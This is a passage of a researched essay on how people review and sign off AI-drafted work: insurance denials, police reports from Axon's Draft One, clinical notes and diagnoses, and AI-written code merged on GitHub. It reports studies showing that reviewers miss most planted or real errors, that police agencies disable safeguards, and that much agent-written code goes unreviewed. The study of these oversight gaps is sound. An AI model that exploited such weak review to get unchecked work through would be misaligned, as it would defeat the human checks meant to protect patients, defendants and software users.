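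This limits what sampling can do. A lawyer can defend a search of a million emails by showing that a random sample contained no mistakes, because the other side is entitled only to a reasonable effort. If Cigna checked 300 random PxDx denials and found no mistakes, up to about 1% of the rest could still be wrong, which would be about 3,000 people among 300,000 denials. The sample would be good evidence that the list of diagnoses works well, but patients outside the sample would still not have had a doctor's decision. Britain's data protection regulator takes the same view of spot checks in its draft guidance on meaningful human involvement.

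A medical director also has less reason to approve a batch as a whole. The parts of a document can explain or contradict each other, as the Centro accounts did, so someone has to read them together. The director learns nothing about one patient's blood test from another's, and can set aside a doubtful claim without delaying the others.

The best argument for signing denials in batches is that many claims raise the same question. If a plan covers chemical peels only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can decide once which diagnoses qualify, and repeating the decision for every patient would add work and might produce inconsistent answers. But someone still has to check whether the code on each bill is right and whether anything in that patient's file justifies a different answer. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

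Individual review would be expensive. At three minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for two months. Muney argued that hiring more doctors would add to the cost of medicine, and patients might pay for it through higher premiums. However, an insurer that finds review too expensive can pay the small claims, as Cigna did before PxDx. It can still automate those payments, because the rules require a clinician's decision only when an insurer refuses or cuts back care.

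## Police officers who sign reports drafted by AI

Some American police officers now sign incident reports that an AI system drafted from their body-camera recordings. The best-known tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and many of the cameras. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed denials for patients they knew nothing about, an officer who signs a report was usually at the incident, and so should be better placed than most signers to notice a mistake.

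A police report is generally the only written record of a significant encounter with the police, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and officers draw on it for warrant affidavits, which judges may only skim. Officers may reread it before they testify, months after the event. Most criminal cases in America end in a guilty plea, so often nobody questions the officer about the report under oath. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complained that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

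### From recording to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer gets a draft. Software transcribes the audio, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer picks the recording, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. A standard draft is 300 to 500 words. The officer can also type or dictate extra details for the AI to include. The draft is in the first person unless the agency changes that setting.

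Draft One uses only the words people spoke, not the video. If a suspect silently hands over a knife, it will be missing from the draft unless someone describes it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to talk through what they see and do. Where the transcript lacks a necessary detail, the draft may contain a bracketed gap marked "INSERT". The officer can't submit the report while any of these gaps remain, but can delete them without filling them in.

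Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement. In Axon's default version, the officer acknowledges that they used Draft One, reviewed the report "in detail" and made any necessary edits. They also state that the report accurately represents their recollection and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon's log records this step as signing a "liability disclosure". The signature alone proves only that the officer signed the disclosure, not that they reviewed the report.

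An agency's settings can make the claim about recollection hard to take literally. Officers can normally use only their own recordings, but an agency can let them draft from a colleague's. People in new user roles can read transcripts and use Draft One, but by default they cannot watch the video. An officer could therefore sign a report about events they had neither witnessed nor watched on video. Even an officer who was there may find it hard to separate what they remember from what they have just read in a fluent first-person draft.

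### The draft that disappeared

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records from police agencies and material from Axon. It found that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original AI draft after an officer edited the text, pasted it into the police report and closed the window.

Axon chose this design. In a recorded discussion, its product manager for generative AI said "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that one person writes every version in a word processor, whereas Draft One's text comes from a company's system and the officer then edits it. EFF also asked Axon for clarification but had received no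 answer when it published.

Suppose a man says "yeah" while an officer is talking, only to show that he is listening, and the final report states that he admitted hitting someone. The AI may have misread the "yeah" and the officer missed the mistake, or the AI may have quoted him correctly and the officer turned the quotation into an admission. The recording can show that the report is wrong, but only the first draft can show whether the AI or the officer introduced the error. Without that draft, investigators have to rely on the officer's memory, and an officer who lied could blame the software.

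The missing drafts also make it impossible to tell how well officers catch the AI's errors. If an auditor compares 100 final reports with the recordings and finds 20 errors, all introduced by the AI, the AI may have made only those 20 and the officers caught none, or it may have made 200 and the officers caught 180, or 90%. An auditor with the drafts could tell these cases apart by counting the errors the officers removed.

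Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, which is off by default. Its guide dates the feature to December 2025 and links it to new laws that require agencies to keep those drafts. When an agency turns the option on, the system saves the version the officer saw before inserting it into the report, but none of the edits in between.

A saved draft doesn't show which details came from the officer, because Axon records only that the officer typed or dictated some beforehand, not what they were. If an officer enters something false and the AI includes it, the saved draft will make the error look like the AI's. If a draft had no errors and the officer left it unchanged, the saved copy also doesn't show whether the officer checked it.

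The event log may help in such cases. Axon says on its product page that the log records the creation of the draft and the officer's sign-off. As with the Utah warrants, a very short interval between the two would be evidence that the officer did not review the draft in detail.

### Squirrels and other planted errors

Agencies can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences for the officer to remove. Axon's examples include a spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels and a game of rock-paper-scissors to determine the suspect's fate. The sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview. The software won't let the officer copy or submit the narrative until all of them are removed.

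An officer can't miss a planted error and carry on, as an airport screener can, because the software refuses the report until the error is removed. Every report that gets through has therefore had its planted errors removed, whether the officer found them on a first reading or looked for them only after a refusal. The log entries that Axon describes don't include refused attempts, so a department can't use them to calculate a catch rate.

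Removing the squirrels shows that someone looked at those sentences, but it is little evidence that they caught subtler errors, such as a wrong digit in a number plate or a missing "not" in a suspect's answer. Anyone who skims the page will notice an absurd sentence, but a wrong number plate looks right until the officer checks it against the recording or their notes. Officers might even learn to scan only for nonsense.

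Plausible planted errors, like those researchers have used in experiments with clinicians, would be a better test. The software could change a digit, record whether the officer noticed, and point out the change before the report went anywhere. Axon has good reason to be wary of this, though. According to EFF, the company told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around its safeguards at least three times. A stray mention of a squirrel in a police report is embarrassing, but a false number plate could get the wrong driver arrested.

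Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a case in Heber City, Utah, in which report-writing software, whose maker the article does not name, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. A sergeant said the episode taught the department the importance of correcting such reports. But the error was too obvious to test how carefully people review them. If the film had been a crime drama, the software might have attributed an actor's threat to somebody in the room, which would have been much easier to miss.

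Agencies can also require or recommend that officers change a minimum share of a draft's words, set between 10% and 40%. Removing a planted error doesn't count towards the minimum, but moving words and filling in INSERT gaps do. In a 400-word draft, an officer could meet a 10% minimum by moving a few sentences, without correcting anything. The rule also makes little sense for an accurate draft, since the officer has to change 40 words that were fine.

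Another setting in Draft One blocks its use by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, though agencies can lift either restriction. An officer could get around the restrictions by entering a less serious charge, but the log would record the change. This setting may protect defendants better than inserting absurd sentences about squirrels to check that officers read the draft, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

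### Who uses the safeguards?

There seems to be no public count of the agencies that use Draft One, or of those that have switched on the planted errors. Westword, a Denver newspaper, lists seven Colorado police departments that have adopted the tool, including Aurora, Boulder and Colorado Springs. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number in Michigan. EFF learned that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months because it requires a disclosure that staff can search for. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and could not produce a list. Axon's current guide describes an agency-wide usage report, which should make such lists easier to produce.

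Planted errors appear to be unpopular with police agencies. Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies had given "not-great feedback" on them, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) summarises an investigation by Tekendra Parmar for *Mother Jones*, which found that agencies had turned off tools meant to show which reports AI had written.

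Nobody appears to have published data on whether the squirrels make officers read more carefully. Axon may be able to find out more than anyone else about how officers edit. According to a notice from the company (Axon, 2025), its Draft One edit analysis programme extracts data from participating agencies and removes identifying details.

### The laws in California and Utah

California and Utah now both require officers to disclose AI use and sign that they have reviewed the report, but only California makes agencies keep the first draft. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 524* for the text of California's law, Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)* for its dates, and AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180* for Utah's law.

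| | California, SB 524 | Utah, SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Disclosure | Names each AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of the report | Disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
| What the officer signs | That they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct | That they read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
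| First draft | Agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Record of use | Who used the AI, and which recordings | No requirement |

The signature California requires goes further than Axon's default statement, in which the officer says only that they believe the report matches their recollection. An agency that kept the default wording might not comply. Under state law, an AI draft is also not the officer's statement. The officer adopts the words by signing the final report, so a defence lawyer can't treat a mistake the officer corrected in the draft as something the officer once said.

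SB 524 seems to have changed Draft One before it affected any court case. EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it didn't keep first drafts. An option to keep them became available just before the law took effect, but California agencies still have to turn it on, and the statutory section contains no penalty for those that don't.

Utah's law requires a claim of review but not the record that would best help to test it. In 2026 State Senator Stephanie Pitcher, who had sponsored the original law, proposed a partial remedy. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which safeguards their AI tools offered, including planted errors and minimum edits, and whether officers had to use them or could switch them off. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement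 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists no vote in the House, which sent the bill back in March.

### Does it save time?

Axon claims that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Some Colorado departments told Westword that it frees 30 to 40% of an officer's time. Both can be true only if officers spend 60 to 80% of their working hours on reports, which is hard to believe.

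Independent evidence is less favourable. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, studied the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had access to Draft One. He compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports, and found that the tool did not make report writing faster. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that the police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it.

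Officers in Lafayette had a worse experience with Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in the fields of a form. In emails that *Forbes* obtained and Techdirt quotes, they complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when the recording was clear. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool. These results don't carry over directly to Draft One, but an officer could catch a planted sentence about a squirrel and still miss errors like these.

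Filing times are an awkward measure of success because an officer saves the most time by signing the draft unread and may save none by checking it against the recording. To find out whether the tool improves reports, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of AI-drafted reports with that of reports officers wrote themselves, which also contain mistakes.

### Prosecutors who refuse the reports

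The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has told police that it won't accept narratives written with AI assistance. In a memo that EFF quotes, the office said it had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but did not fear new technology, and it hoped that such reports would soon become reliable. It therefore objected to the quality of current tools, and evidently did not think an officer's signature made up for their flaws.

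Other prosecutors have been less strict. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report, and in September 2026 the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, urged caution.

Axon answers such doubts by pointing out that many officers already dictate reports over the phone and then sign off on their accuracy. The comparison works best when an officer dictates the whole account to Draft One, which some agencies allow. It is weaker when Draft One works from a recording of several people talking. A typist takes down what the officer has decided to say, but Draft One selects what to include, so the officer has to notice what it left out.

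## Clinicians who approve AI drafts

Researchers have given clinicians AI drafts with plausible errors, rather than absurd ones like Draft One's, and counted how many got past them.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending, and four of the drafts were faulty. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and only one doctor addressed all four. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and many faulty drafts were sent unedited.

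Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, even though they had just missed most of the errors. Such a survey would have falsely reassured a hospital that relied on it.

The catch rate in daily work could be higher or lower than one third. A doctor who knows the patient is more likely to notice a wrong detail. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and faulty drafts may be rarer in daily work than in this set, where they made up more than a fifth. In live pilots, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few such drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending.

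*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study with an even lower catch rate. Junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for simulated encounters. About one in eight found none. The group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that people will read the most dangerous passages most carefully.

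*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, 1.47% of which contained hallucinations. If errors are independent, a 40-sentence note has a 45% chance of containing at least one hallucination. A reviewer who catches 15.8% of them lowers the chance of signing a note with a hallucination to 39%, and one who catches a third lowers it to 33%. Newer models may well hallucinate less, but that would not improve reviewers' catch rates.

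### Errors that a reader can't see

Review works much better on some errors than on others. *For the record*, an article on voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often replaces a word with one that makes no sense in the sentence, which a reader can spot without checking anything else.

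*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that shows how much the type of error matters. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either conventional discharge documents or AI drafts that a doctor edited and signed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. They compared the AI's own mistakes, rather than planted ones, with those that remained after the doctors' edits.

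The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they caught some kinds of error more often than others. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the AI had added, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice if the draft describes an examination that never took place. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because it reads like ordinary medical prose. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either could appear in a list of past illnesses. To tell which is right, the doctor has to remember the patient's history or check the original note.

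Some errors survived, but the researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. However, only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the result is still compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 5% in AI-assisted records.

An omission leaves nothing on the page to check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, and that doctors may need access to the source data to verify a summary. Omissions were also more common in the evaluation of 12,999 sentences, at a rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* cites a study in which summaries by GPT-4, an older model, left out clinically relevant information in 47 of 100 emergency cases.

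A clinician can check every sentence of an AI-drafted summary against the record, confirm that each one is true, and still not notice that the patient's penicillin allergy is missing. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the record and check whether each important item is in the draft. A doctor who knows the patient well may be able to do this from memory, but one who took over the ward that morning can't.

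AI can also prevent omissions. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* examines clinicians' comments about software that drafts notes from recorded visits. One clinician said the AI had captured many details that they might have forgotten. Another preferred to cut a long draft because they "would rather remove extra information than overlook something important". This is sensible because a reader can't see what a draft has left out.

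### What editing added to the drafts

Most of these studies count the errors that reviewers missed. They don't show whether a reviewed AI note is better or worse than the note a doctor would have written alone, or whether the review improved the AI draft. Song, Park and colleagues tested both in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, published in October 2025.

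Six emergency physicians at a large hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other doctors scored all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| Average score | Doctor alone | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
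| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored better than the doctors' own notes on every measure, but most of the improvement came from the AI drafts. Editing made the drafts more concise but seemed to make them slightly less complete and correct. That harm may not be real, because the raters saw each AI draft six times, once for each physician, and might have come to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. The raters also agreed only modestly about correctness. The safest reading is that editing made the notes shorter and, on average, no more accurate.

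The researchers also searched the 50 drafts for errors and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One false treatment in 50 notes barely changes the average score, but it could mislead the next doctor who sees the patient. The approval step may therefore be worth keeping to catch rare errors, even if it doesn't improve the typical note. One fabrication is too little evidence to say how reliably doctors catch them. A hospital deciding whether to keep the step would also have to count the correct details that doctors delete.

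Six of the drafts omitted something. The researchers looked for the missing items in the notes that the physicians had written alone, and 21 of those 36 notes left them out too. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were unimportant. They may be right, but the result could also mean that doctors often forget the same things as the AI. The researchers do not report how often the physicians restored a missing item when they edited the draft, which would have directly tested whether review catches omissions.

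### The case for trusting the drafts

Other studies suggest that AI drafts are often at least as good as what doctors write. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a comparison based on 1,294 hospital stays, in which 12 doctors judged summaries without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who revised accounts of hospital stays changed an average of 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text.

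These are measures of approval and editing, and clinicians may approve fluent writing without editing it, whether or not it is true. But clinicians' own notes also contain mistakes, and a hospital that rejected every imperfect AI draft might end up with worse records.

Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, describes a trial in which AI drafts of heart-scan reports were noninferior to human ones, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance. The cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which ones AI had written. Without a label, they could not have checked the AI drafts more closely or looked for the kinds of mistake that AI tends to make.

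The most encouraging evidence from routine care is a ten-week pilot at Stanford, in which AI wrote nightly summaries of hospital stays for 11 doctors. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the system produced 1,274 summaries and doctors used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. The doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. They thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk.

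The doctors reported omissions in 25% of these summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. So doctors can notice omissions, at least when they are treating the patient and are asked to look for them. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains that many of the missing items concerned events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. A reviewer who compared the draft only with the notes the AI had read would have missed both.

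The doctors in the Stanford pilot could report only the errors they noticed. If they had missed two thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, the summaries would have looked much safer than they were. The pilot is good evidence that the summaries caused no obvious trouble on one ward, and that they made the work less draining, since average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale. To measure the errors the doctors missed, someone else would have had to compare the signed summaries with the patients' records.

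### How long clinicians spend on a draft

Hospital record systems can log when a clinician opens a draft and when they sign it, much as Utah's system does for warrants. Few published studies seem to use such logs to measure how long clinicians spend reviewing AI notes. Researchers have mostly timed clinicians in trials and simulations, and the results vary widely.

The physicians in Seoul spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI draft and 69.5 seconds on each note they wrote themselves. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that a physician in an orthopaedic office took 55 seconds on average to edit an AI note and 81 to write one. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that doctors in simulated primary care visits spent 100 seconds on documentation with AI and 329 without it. *For the record* cites another simulation in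 which clinicians took four and a half minutes to edit each draft.

A short review time can be reasonable for a short note. One of Song and colleagues' examples has fewer than 60 words in English, so an ordinary reader could finish it in about 15 seconds. That leaves 17 seconds to fix the wording, which is hardly enough time to go through the patient's record. The physicians in Seoul had also written up every case an hour earlier. A doctor who didn't already know the case would presumably need longer, or would catch less.

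AI often saves less time than a proper check would take. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians who used AI drafts answered patients about 20 seconds faster. Looking up a single test result could easily take that long. In the simulated primary care visits, AI saved almost four minutes of documentation but did not make the visits significantly shorter. The doctors spent 40 seconds scrolling through text, up from ten, which may mean some of them were checking the draft.

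### When the AI's advice is wrong

A doctor may miss a wrong detail in a draft because they didn't read it closely, but automation bias can mislead even a doctor who has looked at the evidence. Experiments on diagnosis show this most clearly, because the clinician gets one AI judgement at a time, along with everything needed to check it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82%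 to 46%.

Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from AI errors either. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians assess patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on recovered little of the loss. Another study, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

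### Training doctors to distrust the AI

One possible remedy is to teach clinicians how AI goes wrong. In a 2026 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They then worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

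In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The faulty suggestion was ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and it cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the physicians' information. A physician who checked that claim against the case would have had a good reason to reject the suggestion.

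Bihorac reports that physicians with access to faulty suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it averaged 84.9%. Only three of the first group's six cases came with faulty suggestions. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with faulty suggestions was about 23 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

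The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to prevent automation bias, and few employers would give staff that much training before asking them to approve AI drafts. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Judging first

Another remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the evidence instead of starting from a ready-made answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

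Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it steadily less accurate. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it.

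Judging first did not improve accuracy overall, and it seems to have reduced accuracy in the last set. The participants who had judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so these figures are also the rates at which participants caught the AI's errors. Flipping a coin would have caught about 50% of them.

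The last set was also unusual because the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. Participants who judged before seeing the advice still gave first answers that were no worse than in earlier sets. Their accuracy fell after they saw the advice, when they replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system made people doubt themselves. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

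Human review also made results worse when the AI was working well. Participants averaged 81% in the first set, but would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the review. The researchers propose two standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. These participants fell short of the first standard when the AI was reliable and of the second after it became unreliable.

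Two other studies had less discouraging results. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists and trainees across China assessed patients' voice recordings, then reconsidered with AI advice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when the AI was wrong, and participants were not clearly more likely to adopt correct advice than incorrect advice. They seem to have improved because the AI was often right, not because they could tell when it was wrong. Some of the gain may also have come from reconsidering the case, which the study can't rule out because no group reconsidered without AI.

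The other study, by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, compared the two sequences directly. Among 70 American physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* reports that both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. But when the AI was given a physician's three suspected diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A physician who tells the AI what they think may therefore get agreement that looks like an independent second opinion. The software could avoid this by recording the physician's view without showing it to the AI.

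Judging first is also hard with documents. A doctor can classify a heart sound in seconds, but the equivalent for a discharge note is writing the note. The physicians in Seoul in effect did this, and the two steps together took longer than writing alone. A doctor could instead list the diagnosis, the medicines and the follow-up plan before opening the draft. None of these trials tested such a list, but it would at least give the doctor something to compare with the draft and might expose an omission.

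A list like this would also help show that the doctor had formed their own view. Schlicker and colleagues needed a record of participants' original answers to see that they had abandoned correct ones. A hospital with such records could find out how often its doctors change their minds and whether they are right to do so.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether anything had changed. The decline would have been hard to notice because each set had only ten recordings and participants had no independent diagnosis to compare with the AI's answers. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such a decline. A hospital that compared a few hundred of the AI's answers with later, confirmed diagnoses could easily notice a fall from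 90% to 60%.

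## Programmers who approve AI-written code and agents' actions

A signed medical note rarely shows which sentences the doctor checked, but programmers' approvals often leave better evidence because code-sharing websites record who commented on which line and when. Some programmers also approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, so researchers can see what happens when many small approvals replace a large one.

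To change a shared program, a programmer usually opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that others can review before it joins the main code and that may alter dozens of files. On GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, reviewers can comment on particular lines, but they approve or ask for changes to the request as a whole. Someone then *merges* the request, which adds all its changes to the main code. An approval is therefore a bundled sign-off, and it doesn't show which lines the reviewer read.

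### How often people review AI-written code

The results of studies from 2026 differ widely. Two of the studies used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that AI coding agents wrote on GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked 33,596 of these requests in popular projects for recorded reviews. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) separated requests opened by an AI agent's own account from those a person opened with an agent's help. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a different collection and followed merged requests into early 2026.

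The table shows the share of pull requests for which each study found no review by a person.

| Pull requests | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all agent requests | 84% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | 70% | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged, opened by a person | 79% | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened by an agent's account | 1.3% | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, mid-2025 | Over 50% | About 14% |
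| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, early 2026 | Close to 14% | About 14% |

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of AI-written requests. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human review. Other papers sometimes wrongly cite 61.4%, the best-known figure from this research, as the share that no human reviewed.

This doesn't mean that 84% of the code entered the software unread. A maintainer, who helps run a project, may read a request and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count such silent approvals as no review. Their total also includes requests that nobody merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which analyses a set of the same size, puts these at about 29% of requests. In projects with both AI-written and human-written requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written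 ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Much of the missing review therefore seems to reflect how these projects normally work.

The gap between 79% and 1.3% may come largely from who counts as a reviewer. If a programmer has an agent write some code and opens the request under their own name, they are the author, so their checking doesn't count as a review. If the agent's account opens the request, the same programmer's comments do count. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written requests appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on who is counted as a reviewer.

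Researchers also disagree about what counts as a review. If we add up the figures from Gao and colleagues, about 56% of the AI-written requests had no feedback from another person, compared with the 84% that Duma and colleagues found in the same collection. Gao and colleagues apparently counted ordinary comments as well as formal reviews. But a comment may not involve much checking. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, and 28% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent.

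Agarwal and colleagues' figures suggest that people merged much AI-written code unchecked at first and later reviewed it about as often as human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, is less reassuring. It counts a request to merge code as reviewed if someone other than the author formally reviewed it. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written requests. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. One person with many agents can easily produce more code than colleagues have time to read, and among those the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

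Newcomers' work got even less attention. Among merged, AI-assisted requests, Gao and colleagues found no outside feedback on 87% of those from people who had written none of the project's existing code, compared with 61% of those from the contributors who had written the most. This seems backwards, since newcomers know the code least. But their changes may have been simple, and some newcomers may have been regular contributors using a second username, which the researchers did not check for.

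### Why the conversations are longer

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they counted only conversations attached to particular lines, so a pull request that nobody commented on doesn't affect the average. Of their 278,790 conversations, only 6,519 began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Most AI-written pull requests could therefore get no human comments, even if those that do get slightly more.

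Longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer inspection, because the rounds include the agents' replies. A reviewer might have to tell an agent twice to fix the same bug. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, instructions to an agent made up 26% of people's comments on AI-written requests and under 2% of their comments on human-written ones.

### Do reviewers relax with practice?

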